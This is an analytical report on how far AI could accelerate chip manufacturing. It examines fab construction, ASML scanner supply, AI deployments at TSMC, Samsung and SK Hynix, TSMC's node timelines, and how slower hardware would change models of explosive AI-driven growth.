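Faster construction would matter more if a shortage of skilled crews limited how many fabs could be started. Suppose there are enough crews to keep 40 fabs under construction for every 100 in operation. They would finish about 13 a year if each took 38 months and about 25 a year if each took 19, so halving the time would double the growth rate. AI that plans construction better would therefore help a lot if it freed up scarce crews, but only a little if companies were waiting for money, customers or tools.

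Exyte attributes the gap in construction speed between Taiwan and the United States to slow permits and to American sites not working around the clock. AI could draft permit applications faster, but an agency would still have to review them and perhaps hold a public hearing. Whether sites work at night depends on labour decisions and local rules. American builders could build twice as fast by matching Taiwan, which is a useful comparison for claims about how much AI planning might speed up construction.

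TSMC's own projects abroad show similar differences. It began building its first Arizona fab in 2021, aiming for production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but it started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in under two years and started volume production about ten months later. The comparison isn't exact because the Japanese fab uses older processes, but installing and testing tools took a substantial part of the time at both sites. AI without robots could help inexperienced technicians with this work, for example by answering questions about a tool's manual, but it couldn't do physical tasks such as connecting pipes.

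Some fabs, such as Intel's in Ohio, are delayed by problems that faster construction would not solve. Intel planned to open the fab in 2025, but Shipkowski (2025), in *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025*, reports a delay of several years after the departure of Intel's chief executive and other setbacks. The US government had set aside at least $1.5 billion for the project.

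### Scanners and other tools

A new fab can't make chips until its tools arrive. The tool whose supply is slowest to grow may be the extreme ultraviolet scanner, which only ASML makes. ASML's annual results show that it sold 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, some of them to memory makers. Its results add up to about 220 sold by the end of 2023, so sales in 2024 enlarged the world's fleet by roughly 20 percent. Capacity grew a little faster because newer scanners process more wafers per hour.

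ASML told investors in November 2022 that it planned to be able to make 90 of these scanners a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold about half that many in 2024, probably because it had too few orders to need full capacity. Adding 90 scanners to the fleet that existed at the end of 2024 would have expanded it by about a third.

This gives a rough check on Davidson's range. If each scanner kept processing the same number of wafers, his 22 percent annual growth would have required about 65 new scanners in 2025, which seems achievable. The 40 percent at the top of his range would have required about 130, well beyond ASML's plan. Even at 22 percent a year, ASML would have to sell nearly 200 scanners in 2030, so it and suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would have to triple their output in five years. Davidson's reader raised this problem. Chipmakers could ease it by using fewer ultraviolet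 exposures per wafer or by getting more wafers through each scanner. AI may well help with both, but neither would make scanners faster to build.

Apparently no published measurement shows that AI has shortened the time needed to build chipmaking tools, such as scanners and etchers, or to install them in a fab. Toolmakers use AI in their products and engineering, so some effect is possible. But the growth in AI chips since 2022 isn't evidence of it, because reallocation, better designs and ordinary investment account for that growth without any contribution from AI. On present evidence, a modeller should set the manufacturing-side acceleration for adding tools at one, meaning no speedup, with some allowance for the possibility that capable robots might speed up the work later.

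### The argument for robot-built fabs

Forethought's chip production loop starts from that later world. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the loop would accelerate on its own at about 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 50 percent for software. They again leave out human obstacles, and they describe the figure as very rough. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Robots and other machines can do all the work of making chips, including building the fabs.
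2. The output can become input. Robots can build more robots and more fabs, which make chips to run more AI.
3. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs.
4. Some of the extra AI works on better robots, so doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and r is above 1.
5. Raw materials don't become scarce fast enough to cancel the gain.

This applies the standard argument for explosive economic growth to one industry. Standard growth models need more workers as well as more machines to double output, and machines can't produce workers. If robots do all the labour, every input can multiply, and even modest improvements in technology make growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues cite the human population as a historical example of the same dynamic. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people could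 farm more land and also thought of better ways to farm it. Population growth has slowed since, but largely because people chose to have fewer children, which wouldn't limit the number of robots.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If people still did some of the work and their number stayed fixed, doubling the robots would no longer double output. Suppose people do 10 percent of the tasks. If machines can partly make up for the shortage of people (a ρ of zero in the equation for research labour and equipment), twice as many machines produce 1.87 times as much, and robot technology has to improve by only 7 percent to make up the difference. With a ρ of −0.5, output falls increasingly behind the number of machines. Ten times as many machines produce about 6.8 times as much, and no number of machines can produce more than 100 times as much. Partial automation could therefore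 still give very large gains, but the more bottlenecks remain, the weaker the claim that growth accelerates.

Full automation also requires more than robots that can work in a fab. Fabs already move wafers by machine and need few people on the production floor. The hard part is automating the rest of the work, such as polishing ASML's mirrors, purifying chemicals, laying foundations, and repairing tools that fail in unexpected ways. Many of these jobs are done by a few specialists at one or two companies, so there is little data to train a robot on. Chip production could run without people only if a good part of the industrial economy were automated too.

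Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity of raw materials, and that production could grow a lot before the Earth's supply runs out. This seems right for the quantity of material in chips, since a finished wafer contains only about 130 grams of silicon. But the capacity to refine very pure quartz, gases and light-sensitive chemicals could run short. The robots would then have to build more refining plants too, which would slow the loop but not limit how far it could go.

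The argument's greatest weakness as a basis for forecasting is that it predicts acceleration without establishing how fast growth starts. The third premise by itself gives an r of exactly 1, which means steady exponential growth at whatever pace robots and fabs can reproduce themselves. Suppose the first doubling takes five years, because robots have to build mines, toolmakers' factories and fabs, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. This loop accelerates, as Davidson and colleagues expect, but it takes more than 20 years to multiply output by 32, while Davidson's steady 22 percent a year takes about 16. The accelerating loop overtakes steady growth only after 11 doublings, when output is about 2,000 times its original level.

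With a first doubling of one year, the same loop would reach 32 times in just over four years. The two cases differ in how quickly machines could build and equip a complete fab, which doesn't affect the 80 percent. Taiwan has the fastest average today, at 19 months for a single fab, using human crews and tools that other factories have already made. Robots working around the clock might be much faster, but a full doubling also includes the time to make those tools and the robots.

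## What AI deployments in fabs have been shown to speed up

Robots do not build fabs yet, but chipmakers already use AI and faster computing in their existing fabs, and some have published figures for the gains. The figures range from about 20 percent to a factor of 50, so the results of a model that used one of them as its manufacturing speedup would depend heavily on which one it used. Almost all of them also describe single tasks rather than manufacturing as a whole.

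### What a good measurement would look like

A speedup figure needs a named baseline before modelers can use it to set an acceleration factor, because "20 times faster" might mean faster than last year's software or faster than a ten-year-old server. The figure should also measure the whole process, for example by the cost of a working chip, the number of wafers a fab finishes each month, or the time a node takes to reach volume production. Ideally, someone who isn't selling the product would check it.

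A foundry could produce such evidence fairly easily. Large fabs consist of several similar sections that often make the same product, so the foundry could switch on a new scheduling system in one section six months before the others. If output then rose 9 percent in that section and 5 percent in the others, the system would account for about 4 percentage points of the increase. Foundries may well run such comparisons, but they have little reason to show rivals the results.

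The claims that companies do publish look like this:

| Deployment | Reported gain | Baseline | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, computational lithography | 20–50% better cost effectiveness or cycle time | The same work on ordinary processors | One computing task |
| TSMC, chemistry simulation | 50 times faster on average | None given | One computing task |
| TSMC, process control | Less variation, no figure | None given | Many steps, but not output or cost |
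| TSMC, scheduling | Higher productivity, no figure | None given | Potentially the whole fab |
| Samsung, computational lithography | 20 times the performance | Unclear | One computing task |
| SK Hynix, virtual metrology | 21.5% less variation | Apparently its own earlier results | One type of process step |

No outsider appears to have checked any of these gains. The Lam Research contest between engineers and algorithms had a clear baseline and was peer-reviewed, but it covered only one simulated etch.

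### TSMC's use of Nvidia software

The four TSMC claims come from Nvidia's June announcement that TSMC was using Nvidia processors and software in its fabs (NVIDIA, 2026). C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, endorsed the work in the announcement but gave no figures of his own. Both companies have an interest in making the work sound impressive, since Nvidia sells the software and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

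Features on an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them during printing. Computational lithography corrects for this by simulating the light and the light-sensitive coating to find a distorted mask (the plate that carries the pattern for one layer) that will print the right shape.

The claimed 20 to 50 percent improvement is ambiguous. "Cycle time" here must mean the time the computation takes, not the time a wafer spends in the fab. If a 50 percent improvement means the same money buys 1.5 times as much computation, the cost of a given computation falls by a third. If it means the time halves, the computation runs twice as fast. It is also unclear from the announcement whether TSMC gets the better cost or the better time on any given job.

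An earlier NVIDIA post gave a much larger figure, with 350 H100 systems replacing 40,000 systems built on ordinary processors, or about 114 old systems for each new one. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because an H100 system costs many times as much as an ordinary server and perhaps only part of the work runs well on it. But a reader who saw only the earlier post could easily overestimate the improvement a hundredfold.

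The 50-fold figure is for simulations of how electrons behave in a material, which help chemists choose new films and gases. The comparison is presumably with the same calculation on ordinary processors.

According to Nvidia, both gains come mainly from running physics calculations on graphics processors, so neither number measures the effect of AI in the usual sense. The gains still belong in a hardware feedback loop, because better chips are speeding up chipmaking, but they don't come from automating engineers' thinking.

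The deployments reported without figures rely more on machine learning. In process control, TSMC reduces hundreds of thousands of measurements from thousands of steps to a smaller set of inputs, which its models use to keep the tools steady. In inspection, image-recognition software sorts defects a few nanometres across, and engineers spend less time labelling examples when a process changes. TSMC is also exploring a virtual copy of a fab, called FabTwin, in which planners can try out tool layouts before any tools are installed.

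Scheduling is the most interesting of these for a model of chip supply. A scheduler chooses which waiting batch each tool should take next, and the fab's output depends on its busiest tools. If a fab's scanners expose wafers 85 percent of the time and a better schedule raises this to 90 percent, the fab finishes about 6 percent more wafers without buying more equipment. Like the gain from better yield, this is a one-time gain with a ceiling, which here is 18 percent, reached if the scanners run all the time. Nvidia describes the gain in productivity as "notable", which could mean 1 percent or 10 percent.

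In October 2026, Y.P. Chyn, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers, described a similar use of AI, which helps engineers compare how efficiently tools run and might raise capacity without new equipment. He didn't give a figure, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's report *談人工智慧四大隱憂 台積共同營運長秦永沛：擔心人們過度相信AI*.

### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung announced in October 2025 that it had reached 20 times the performance in computational lithography with the same Nvidia library TSMC uses. That is so far above TSMC's figure of 1.2 to 1.5 times that the companies are almost certainly measuring different things. Samsung may have timed the part of the calculation that suits graphics processors best, while TSMC's figure seems to include the cost of the machines.

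SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, uses software from Gauss Labs, an AI company it helped set up, for virtual metrology, which means predicting a measurement instead of taking it. Fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers after each step because measuring takes time. Gauss Labs' software estimates the thickness of a newly deposited film on every wafer from the tool's sensor readings, and engineers use the estimates to adjust the settings for later wafers. SK Hynix reported in early 2023 that this had cut process variation by 21.5 percent on average and had also improved yield, though it didn't give a figure for yield.

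The yield gain depends on how much the process varied to begin with. Suppose film thickness follows a bell curve and a chip fails if the thickness falls outside fixed limits. If the limits are two standard deviations from the target, about 4.6 percent of chips fail. Cutting the standard deviation by 21.5 percent reduces failures to 1.1 percent, so the fab gets 3.6 percent more good chips. If the limits are three standard deviations from the target, only 0.3 percent of chips fail before the improvement, and the same cut adds less than 0.3 percent. A mature process is more likely to resemble the second case.

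### Weighting a gain by cost

An overall cost saving depends on the step's share of the total. If a step accounts for a share s of the cost and becomes g times cheaper, the whole process becomes cheaper by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/g)

The table applies this to invented cost shares.

| Step's share of cost | Step becomes 1.5 times cheaper | 50 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
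| 10% | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

A 50-fold gain on a step that makes up 2 percent of the cost saves almost as much as making the step free, about 2 percent of the total. To double the computing power a dollar buys by this route alone, AI would have to act on steps that make up at least half the cost, and if they made up exactly half, it would have to make them free. A large part of a wafer's cost is the purchase price of the tools, and faster software lowers that cost per wafer only by getting more wafers through each tool.

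News coverage sometimes confuses the cost of computing mask patterns with the cost of lithography as a whole. Wccftech's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA* reports in its headline that TSMC is cutting "lithography costs" by up to 50 percent, but the announcement covers only the computing, and lithography also includes the scanners. If lithography were 30 percent of the cost of a wafer, halving it would save 15 percent. If the computing were 2 percent, making it 1.5 times cheaper would save 0.7 percent.

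The share also differs between production and research. A foundry calculates a set of masks once for each chip design. For a phone processor that sells in the tens of millions, it can spread the cost over thousands of wafers, but a test chip on a pilot line might use only a few dozen. Cheaper mask computation could therefore matter more for developing a process than for running it, and engineers might use the savings to try more mask patterns.

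### Finding the longest chain of tasks

The time saved by speeding up a step depends on whether the step is on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, and not on its share of the cost.

In a hypothetical test of a new transistor material, a foundry computes the masks in 30 days, makes them in 15, processes the wafers in 90, and measures and analyses the results in 20, for a total of 155 days. A typical set of masks takes 30 million hours of processor time to compute, according to Nvidia's figures, which is roughly 30 days on 40,000 processors. While the wafers are in the fab, chemists spend 60 days simulating materials for the next test.

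| What changes | Length of the chain | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 155 days | 1 |
| Mask computation runs 1.5 times as fast | 145 days | 1.07 |
| Chemistry simulation runs 50 times as fast | 155 days | 1 |
| Wafers finish 1.5 times as fast | 125 days | 1.24 |

The 50-fold gain saves no time, because the chemists would have finished before the wafers anyway. If the foundry had to wait for the simulation before it could compute the masks, the chain would take 215 days, and the faster simulation would cut it to 156, a speedup of 1.4. The same 50-fold gain could therefore speed up the chain by anywhere from zero to 40 percent, depending on how the foundry organises its work.

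Faster simulation may also let chemists screen 50 times as many materials and pick a better one for the first test, a benefit this calculation leaves out. If that removed one of four rounds of testing, the project would go 1.33 times as fast. Nvidia doesn't report whether TSMC has needed fewer test wafers since it started using the software, which would be much more informative than the speed of the simulation.

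### Dates of new nodes

If AI had already made process research much faster, new nodes should be arriving sooner. TSMC's dates are public, so anyone can check.

| Node | Volume production | Time since previous node | Gain in logic density that TSMC advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | 2 years | 80% over N7 |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | 2.5 years | 70% over N5 |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3 years | Up to 20% over N3E, an improved N3 |
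| A14 | Second half of 2028 (planned) | About 3 years | More than 20% over N2 |

The dates fit TSMC's annual report for 2024, which describes N3 as in its third year of volume production, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*, which quotes TSMC's statement that N2 started on schedule. The intervals between nodes grew longer from N5 to N2, then stayed about the same, and the improvement at each node hasn't grown to compensate. TSMC advertised N2 as 10 to 15 percent faster than N3E at the same power, and promises that A14 will be up to 15 percent faster than N2.

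The table leaves out the improved versions that TSMC releases between full nodes. *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported a company roadmap with N2P and A16 arriving in 2026 and N2X in 2027. Counting these alongside N2 and A14 would show a new process nearly every year, and a reader might mistake the longer product list for faster research.

Steady intervals between nodes don't show that AI has been useless, because each node may be harder than the last. Suppose A14 took 30 percent more work than N2 and TSMC put in 15 percent more research effort. To keep the interval at three years, that effort must have been about 1.13 times as productive, and AI could account for part of the gain. If A14 took only 15 percent more work, no productivity gain would have been needed. Nobody outside TSMC knows how much more work A14 took.

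The dates are better evidence against large speedups. A tenfold speedup of the whole process would fit a steady interval only if A14 had needed more than 11 times as much work as N2, which is hard to believe. So AI has probably not yet sped up the development of TSMC's nodes by anything close to the factors in the models.

"So far" matters because, if a node takes five to seven years, as Wei says, work on A14 began between 2021 and 2023, when AI could do much less than it can now. TSMC announced the 2028 target in April 2025 and kept to it in July 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*). Even if its research went faster, TSMC might not bring the date forward, because customers plan their chips around it. It could use the extra time to improve yield before launch.

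A node that TSMC began developing in 2026 would reach volume production between 2031 and 2033 on the present schedule, so production dates won't be a fair test of current AI for years. The number of test wafers engineers use to reach a given defect density would be an earlier sign, but foundries don't publish it.

### What TSMC's executives say about AI in research

Y.J. Mii, co-chief operating officer with Chyn, took questions from students at National Taiwan University on 15 September 2026. He compared AI to a three-year-old Superman, very strong but unable to tell right from wrong or to see what harm it might do. 聯合新聞網's *米玉傑：AI像「三歲超人」 再強也不能取代人做最後決定*, which gives the fullest account of his views on research, reports him saying that AI can gather information and suggest answers, but that people will still have to make the final decisions for the next few years.

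He was more hopeful about AI in chip design than in manufacturing. A design problem has clear inputs and outputs, and a chip with tens of billions of transistors has too many possible arrangements for people to search by hand. A new manufacturing process such as A14 involves too many unknowns. Some problems remain unsolved because no existing material or machine can do what the engineers want, so better suggestions from AI don't help.

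Accounts differ slightly on how pessimistic Mii was. 李's *研发作用有限？* relays a Bloomberg report that TSMC doesn't currently expect AI to play much of a role in developing the next generation of technology. In 聯合新聞網's *台積電米玉傑形容AI像3歲超人 能力強大但不知會造成什麼傷害*, Mii says only that AI's help is fairly limited for now, and admits that he isn't very good at using AI tools himself.

Mii's description of process research supports the low ceilings on speedup that follow from treating equipment and labour as complements. But the limit TSMC faces may not apply to the whole industry. If TSMC needs a better scanner, AI might help ASML design one, as in Forethought's central case, though TSMC would still have to wait for the machine.

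Secrecy is another reason to be cautious about Mii's remarks. He said that TSMC is conservative about using AI with sensitive research data because it fears leaks. If TSMC keeps its process data from the most capable AI systems, their small contribution partly reflects how little the company uses them. TSMC could run capable models on its own machines, and their contribution might then grow quickly.

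Chyn worries more about engineers trusting AI too much. An engineer who accepted a wrong process setting without checking it could ruin many wafers. If a finished wafer sells for $20,000, a batch of 25 is worth half a million dollars, so an hour of an engineer's time to check a change costs little by comparison. Fabs will therefore probably keep requiring human approval long after AI could do most of the analysis. Approval adds little time to a 90-day experiment, but it would be a significant share of the total if AI and better tools cut the experiment to a few days.

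### Narrow tools and general researchers

Virtual metrology, defect inspection and process control mostly use narrow machine learning. Engineers train a model on sensor readings or images from their own fab to do one job, such as predicting the thickness of a film. It can't suggest a new transistor or work out why a pilot line keeps producing cracked films. The AI in the Full Takeoff Model and in Forethought's chip technology loop can do any cognitive task that an engineer can, so the gains from narrow tools are weak evidence of how much that AI would speed up chip manufacturing.

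Chipmakers use general AI too, but mainly for office work and programming. Chyn said that AI now writes about 35 percent of the code produced by TSMC's software engineers, who review and test it before use. If writing code takes 40 percent of their week and the AI's share took them no time, they would work 1.16 times as fast. Reviewing takes time, so the real gain is smaller, and software engineers are only part of the staff.

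AI also collects data from different systems and looks for anomalies, work that used to take up much of an engineer's day. In 聯合新聞網's *台積秦永沛：盼用AI降低人力需求 籲大學開設AI通識課、培養梳型人才*, Chyn says he hopes this will reduce the need to hire. He also says TSMC's workforce grew about 80 percent between 2020 and 2026 while revenue roughly quadrupled, which works out to about 2.2 times as much revenue per employee. He didn't credit AI with this, and the increase isn't good evidence of an AI speedup, because customers were buying more expensive wafers over the same period.

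Current AI tools fall far short of what the models assume. Mii said that developing a process node takes 4,000 to 5,000 research staff, or 5,000 to 6,000 people including operations, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電共同營運長米玉傑妙喻：AI像「三歲的超人」*. If an AI researcher could do the work of 60 people, as Davidson estimates, about 80 copies would match the whole research staff. Any company with such an AI could run far more than 80 copies, so TSMC would have no reason to describe AI's help as limited.

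Years ago TSMC added research hours and nothing else, through a programme called Nighthawk that put research engineers on night shifts so that development could continue around the clock. Chyn said the company stopped it after six months because research "needs brainpower, not labour". He credits later improvements in research to closer cooperation between researchers and factory staff, which TSMC adopted after serious trouble with its 40-nanometre process, according to 聯合新聞網's *跨代論壇…秦永沛：AI非萬能 最終判斷在人*.

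Davidson's estimate counts working without sleep or leisure as a factor of three in an AI researcher's favour. Nighthawk's failure suggests that more hours of work at the same skill level don't speed up process research in proportion. It doesn't refute him, because night shifts tire people but wouldn't tire an AI. To avoid the same result, though, AI engineers would have to be better than TSMC's present staff at choosing experiments or learning from them.

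## How the models' conclusions change when manufacturing is slower

Modellers use the hardware feedback loop to estimate whether growth accelerates once AI does the research, and how soon. Slow fabs and weak returns to process research affect how soon growth accelerates much more than whether it does.

### The condition for accelerating growth

In their 2026 working paper on innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The amount of work AI can do depends on how many chips the world buys, how much computation each dollar of chips provides, and how efficient the software is. Suppose this AI labour doubles. Four things follow:

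- Companies that make ordinary goods and services produce more, and the extra income buys more chips.
- Research outside computing speeds up, which makes the whole economy more productive and so also pays for more chips.
- Software research speeds up, so each chip does more useful work.
- Hardware research speeds up, so each dollar buys more computation.

If these gains together amount to more than another doubling of AI labour, growth accelerates. If they amount to less, each round of gains is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. For an economy with these four sectors, growth accelerates when

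a(goods) + a(general research) × r(general research)/w + a(software) × r(software) + a(hardware) × r(hardware) > 1

Each a is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, and each r is the return to research in that sector. The labour share, w, is the part of national income that goes to workers. Dividing by w accounts for the extra investment in machines that follows when the economy becomes more productive.

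The same four economists later summarised the results for a general audience. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, the same share in each. They take the returns to research from Bloom and his co-authors and from a 2024 study of AI algorithms. Values of 5 for hardware, 1 for software and 0.32 for general research, with a labour share of 60 percent, reproduce the threshold:

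| Sector | Contribution to the sum if AI did every task |
|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 |
| General research | 0.53 |
| Software research | 1 |
| Hardware research | 5 |
| Total | 7.53 |

The threshold is 1 divided by 7.53, or 13.3 percent. Hardware research supplies two thirds of the 7.53, so the threshold depends mostly on that contribution, which the evidence from fabs puts in doubt.

The column also says that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. With these values, it contributes five times as much as automating a task in final goods production and about ten times as much as automating one in general research, so the column probably swaps the two comparisons.

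Growth speeds up well before the threshold. According to the column, long-run growth doubles when AI does 8 percent of tasks. The sum is then 0.6, so each round of gains leads to another 60 percent as large. The rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain, which is roughly consistent with the doubling.

The working paper also simulates a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in that case is about 1.33. Software research contributes exactly 1, which would give steady growth by itself, and hardware research contributes 0.25 of the remaining 0.33. The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks.

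### Thresholds with a weaker hardware sector

The next table gives the thresholds for other values of r in hardware. The last column shows a case in which AI does all software research, but r for software is 0.7, which is too low for software progress to accelerate by itself.

| r for hardware | Basis | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Automation needed outside software if AI does all software research |
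|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Chips sold since 2023 | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | Davidson's fit | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | Cognitive labour only | 18% | 7% |
| 1.8 | *GATE*'s default | 23% | 9% |
| 1.4 | A14's density gain | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | No hardware loop | 39% | 20% |

Cutting hardware's r from 5 to 1.4 roughly doubles both thresholds, but a modeller who expects AI to take over most cognitive work would still expect growth to accelerate. If AI automated tasks only in hardware research, the threshold would rise more, from 20 percent of tasks to 71 percent.

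The case for 1.4 is also weaker for hardware as a whole than for manufacturing. If 1.4 of the total of 5 came from process research and the rest from chip design, and AI did nothing for process research, the threshold would rise only from 13 to 16 percent. This split probably gives design too much credit, since some of designers' past gains came from using the extra transistors that foundries gave them. But it shows why disappointing results at TSMC don't settle the question for a model that combines all hardware research.

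Growth also takes a long time to accelerate noticeably when the sum is only slightly above 1. According to the column, output might then take many decades to diverge. In the six-year simulation, replacing 5 with 1.4 lowers the sum from 1.33 to 1.15. If growth starts at the same rate, the time to the singularity (when the equations give infinite output) in a model with a single loop is inversely proportional to the sum's excess over 1. By that rule, six years would become about 13, but this is only a rough guide because the simulation has several loops that run at different speeds.

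### Adding up the loops

In their Forethought note, Davidson and colleagues use a simpler version of the same condition. Growth accelerates if the r values of the loops add up to more than 1. The rule works because software and chips multiply each other's effects. If doubling research makes software and chips each 1.5 times as good, AI labour rises by a factor of 2.25, although neither loop would accelerate alone.

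They estimate that r is about 1 for software and about 4 for chip technology. Their odds of acceleration for single loops and for combinations, again leaving aside human obstacles, are:

| Loops involved | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

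The combined odds are lower than if the loops were independent, because the Forethought researchers expect them to succeed or fail together. If more computing power doesn't make AI much more intelligent, both hardware loops are weaker, and if more intelligence doesn't help much with research, all the loops are weaker. With independent odds of 50 and 65 percent, at least one of software and chip technology would accelerate 82 percent of the time, even before counting cases where only the total is above 1.

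A physical bottleneck in chip research, such as a shortage of pilot lines, would slow the chip technology loop without affecting algorithms tested on existing chips. Someone who thinks manufacturing is the main obstacle should therefore lower the 65 percent figure substantially and the 75 percent figure less, and leave the 50 percent figure unchanged.

The combined r for software and chip technology can fall as AI labour grows. If equipment stays fixed and ρ is −0.5, Forethought's r of 4 for chip technology drops below 1 when cognitive labour reaches about 70 times today's level, and to 0.3 at 1,000 times. With an r of 0.7 for software, the total falls from 4.7 to 1.0 at 1,000 times, and acceleration stops.

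The 13 percent threshold has the same weakness, because Davidson and colleagues in effect set ρ to zero. They say that in an economy with bottlenecks, AI labour would matter less as it became more abundant. They call this effect endogenous dampening and discuss it with reference to a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They answer that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

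Many of the fab tasks that remain to be automated are physical, so AI can take them over only as fast as companies build robots that can do them. Nobody has good data on how fast that would be, or on which research tasks would take longest to automate.

### What a delay does to an accelerating loop

The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on how long manufacturing takes. A loop with an r of 2 accelerates whether a better chip takes a month or ten years to reach a data centre, but the first results arrive much later with the ten-year delay.

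Suppose AI does all hardware research, the number of chips is fixed, and r is 2. At the start, a year of research adds 20 percent to everything learned so far. Better chips replace the old ones all at once after a delay, during which the AI researchers have to keep using the old chips.

| Delay | Improvement in chips in use after four years | Time until chips in use are 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
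| None | 25 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 8.5 years |
| 2 years | 2 times | 11.5 years |
| 4 years | None | 16.6 years |

All four loops accelerate, but a government planning four years ahead would see revolutionary change in the first and none in the last. The solution to the equations also becomes infinite after five years if there is no delay, but any fixed delay prevents this because the chips in use at any moment come from research that finished earlier.

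A loop that doesn't accelerate can stay ahead of one that does for several years. With an r of 0.8 and no delay, chips would become twice as good after 4.7 years, compared with 6.1 years with an r of 2 and a four-year delay. The accelerating loop would overtake after about seven and a half years and eventually be far ahead, since the loop with an r of 0.8 would take 54 years to make chips 100 times better.

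The example is too pessimistic in leaving out that AI might shorten the delay as it improves, as Forethought expects. But it is also too optimistic, because no company replaces all its chips on one day, and a new process node takes more than four years.

### Takeoff with slower chips

The Full Takeoff Model's default delay is one year. The effect of a longer delay would depend on how strongly chips respond to extra research. The table below assumes that AI multiplies hardware research tenfold at the start of a three-year takeoff, and that chips on sale keep improving at the old rate of 28 percent a year until the delay has passed.

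| Response of chips to research | Gain in three years, no delay | Gain with a 1-year delay | Gain with a 2.5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (λ = 0.4, as in GATE's source) | 7.9 times | 5.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Strong (r = 5, no penalty for crowding) | 98 times | 42 times | 6 times |

The slower chip manufacturing is, the more of the takeoff has to come from software and from spending more on chips. Suppose going from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power. With a one-year delay and the weak response, better chips supply 18 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. A 2.5-year delay cuts their share to 11 percent. With the strong response, the same increase in delay cuts it from 41 to 20 percent.

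If software and spending kept the same pace, the longer delay would add two or three months to the three-year takeoff with the weak response and about eight months with the strong one. These are simple calculations, not runs of Davidson's simulation, which also lets AI affect chip research through the wider economy. But they suggest that slow fabs would lengthen the takeoff without changing its general character, unless software progress also depended on new chips.

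Chip supply has a larger effect on how many AI systems can run. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects computing to be cheap enough that once AI can do a task, it will usually cost less than a person. But he adds in a footnote that when AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, demand could push chip prices up, which would make chip supply the main limit on the number of AIs. One of his milestones is the year when the world could run 10 billion AIs that can do virtually any cognitive task.

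He uses a standard estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. If an AI as capable as a person needed the same speed, 10 billion such AIs would need 10 billion H100s, 100 times the stock that Dean forecast for the end of 2027. How long it would take to reach that number depends on how fast the stock grows after 2027.

| Growth in computing power | Time to grow 100-fold, software fixed | Time if software also becomes three times as efficient each year |
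|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times a year (Dean's rate to 2027) | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.7 times a year (his slower growth in chip output, with the same improvement in chips) | 8.8 years | 2.8 years |

If software stalled, slower manufacturing would cause a delay of about three years. If software kept improving at about the rate researchers have estimated for the recent past, the delay would be about five months. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, which would move all the dates.

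### Researchers who leave hardware out

Some recent work on accelerating AI progress hardly includes chip manufacturing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where AI speeds up its own development through software alone, while the stock of computing power stays roughly constant. They reason that a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

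Their worked example starts from estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and assumes that the efficiency of AI training first doubles in 4.5 months. On average, each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. TSMC's customers need two to three years to design a complex chip on a new process, so the software explosion could be well under way before any chip that AI had helped to design from scratch went on sale.

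They set the hardware loop aside, but they write that improvements in hardware could make an explosion more likely. They mention that AI already helps design chips and that robots might later automate production. Tom Davidson, one of the paper's co-authors, is also among those who expect a strong hardware loop.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also hold computing power fixed in their basic model. They include a version in which AI raises income and the income buys more chips, but concentrate on the basic model, partly because they expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower. They leave modeling separate software, hardware and data sectors to later work.

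Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that the software loop isn't yet strong enough to accelerate on its own. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic staff reported that its AI made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

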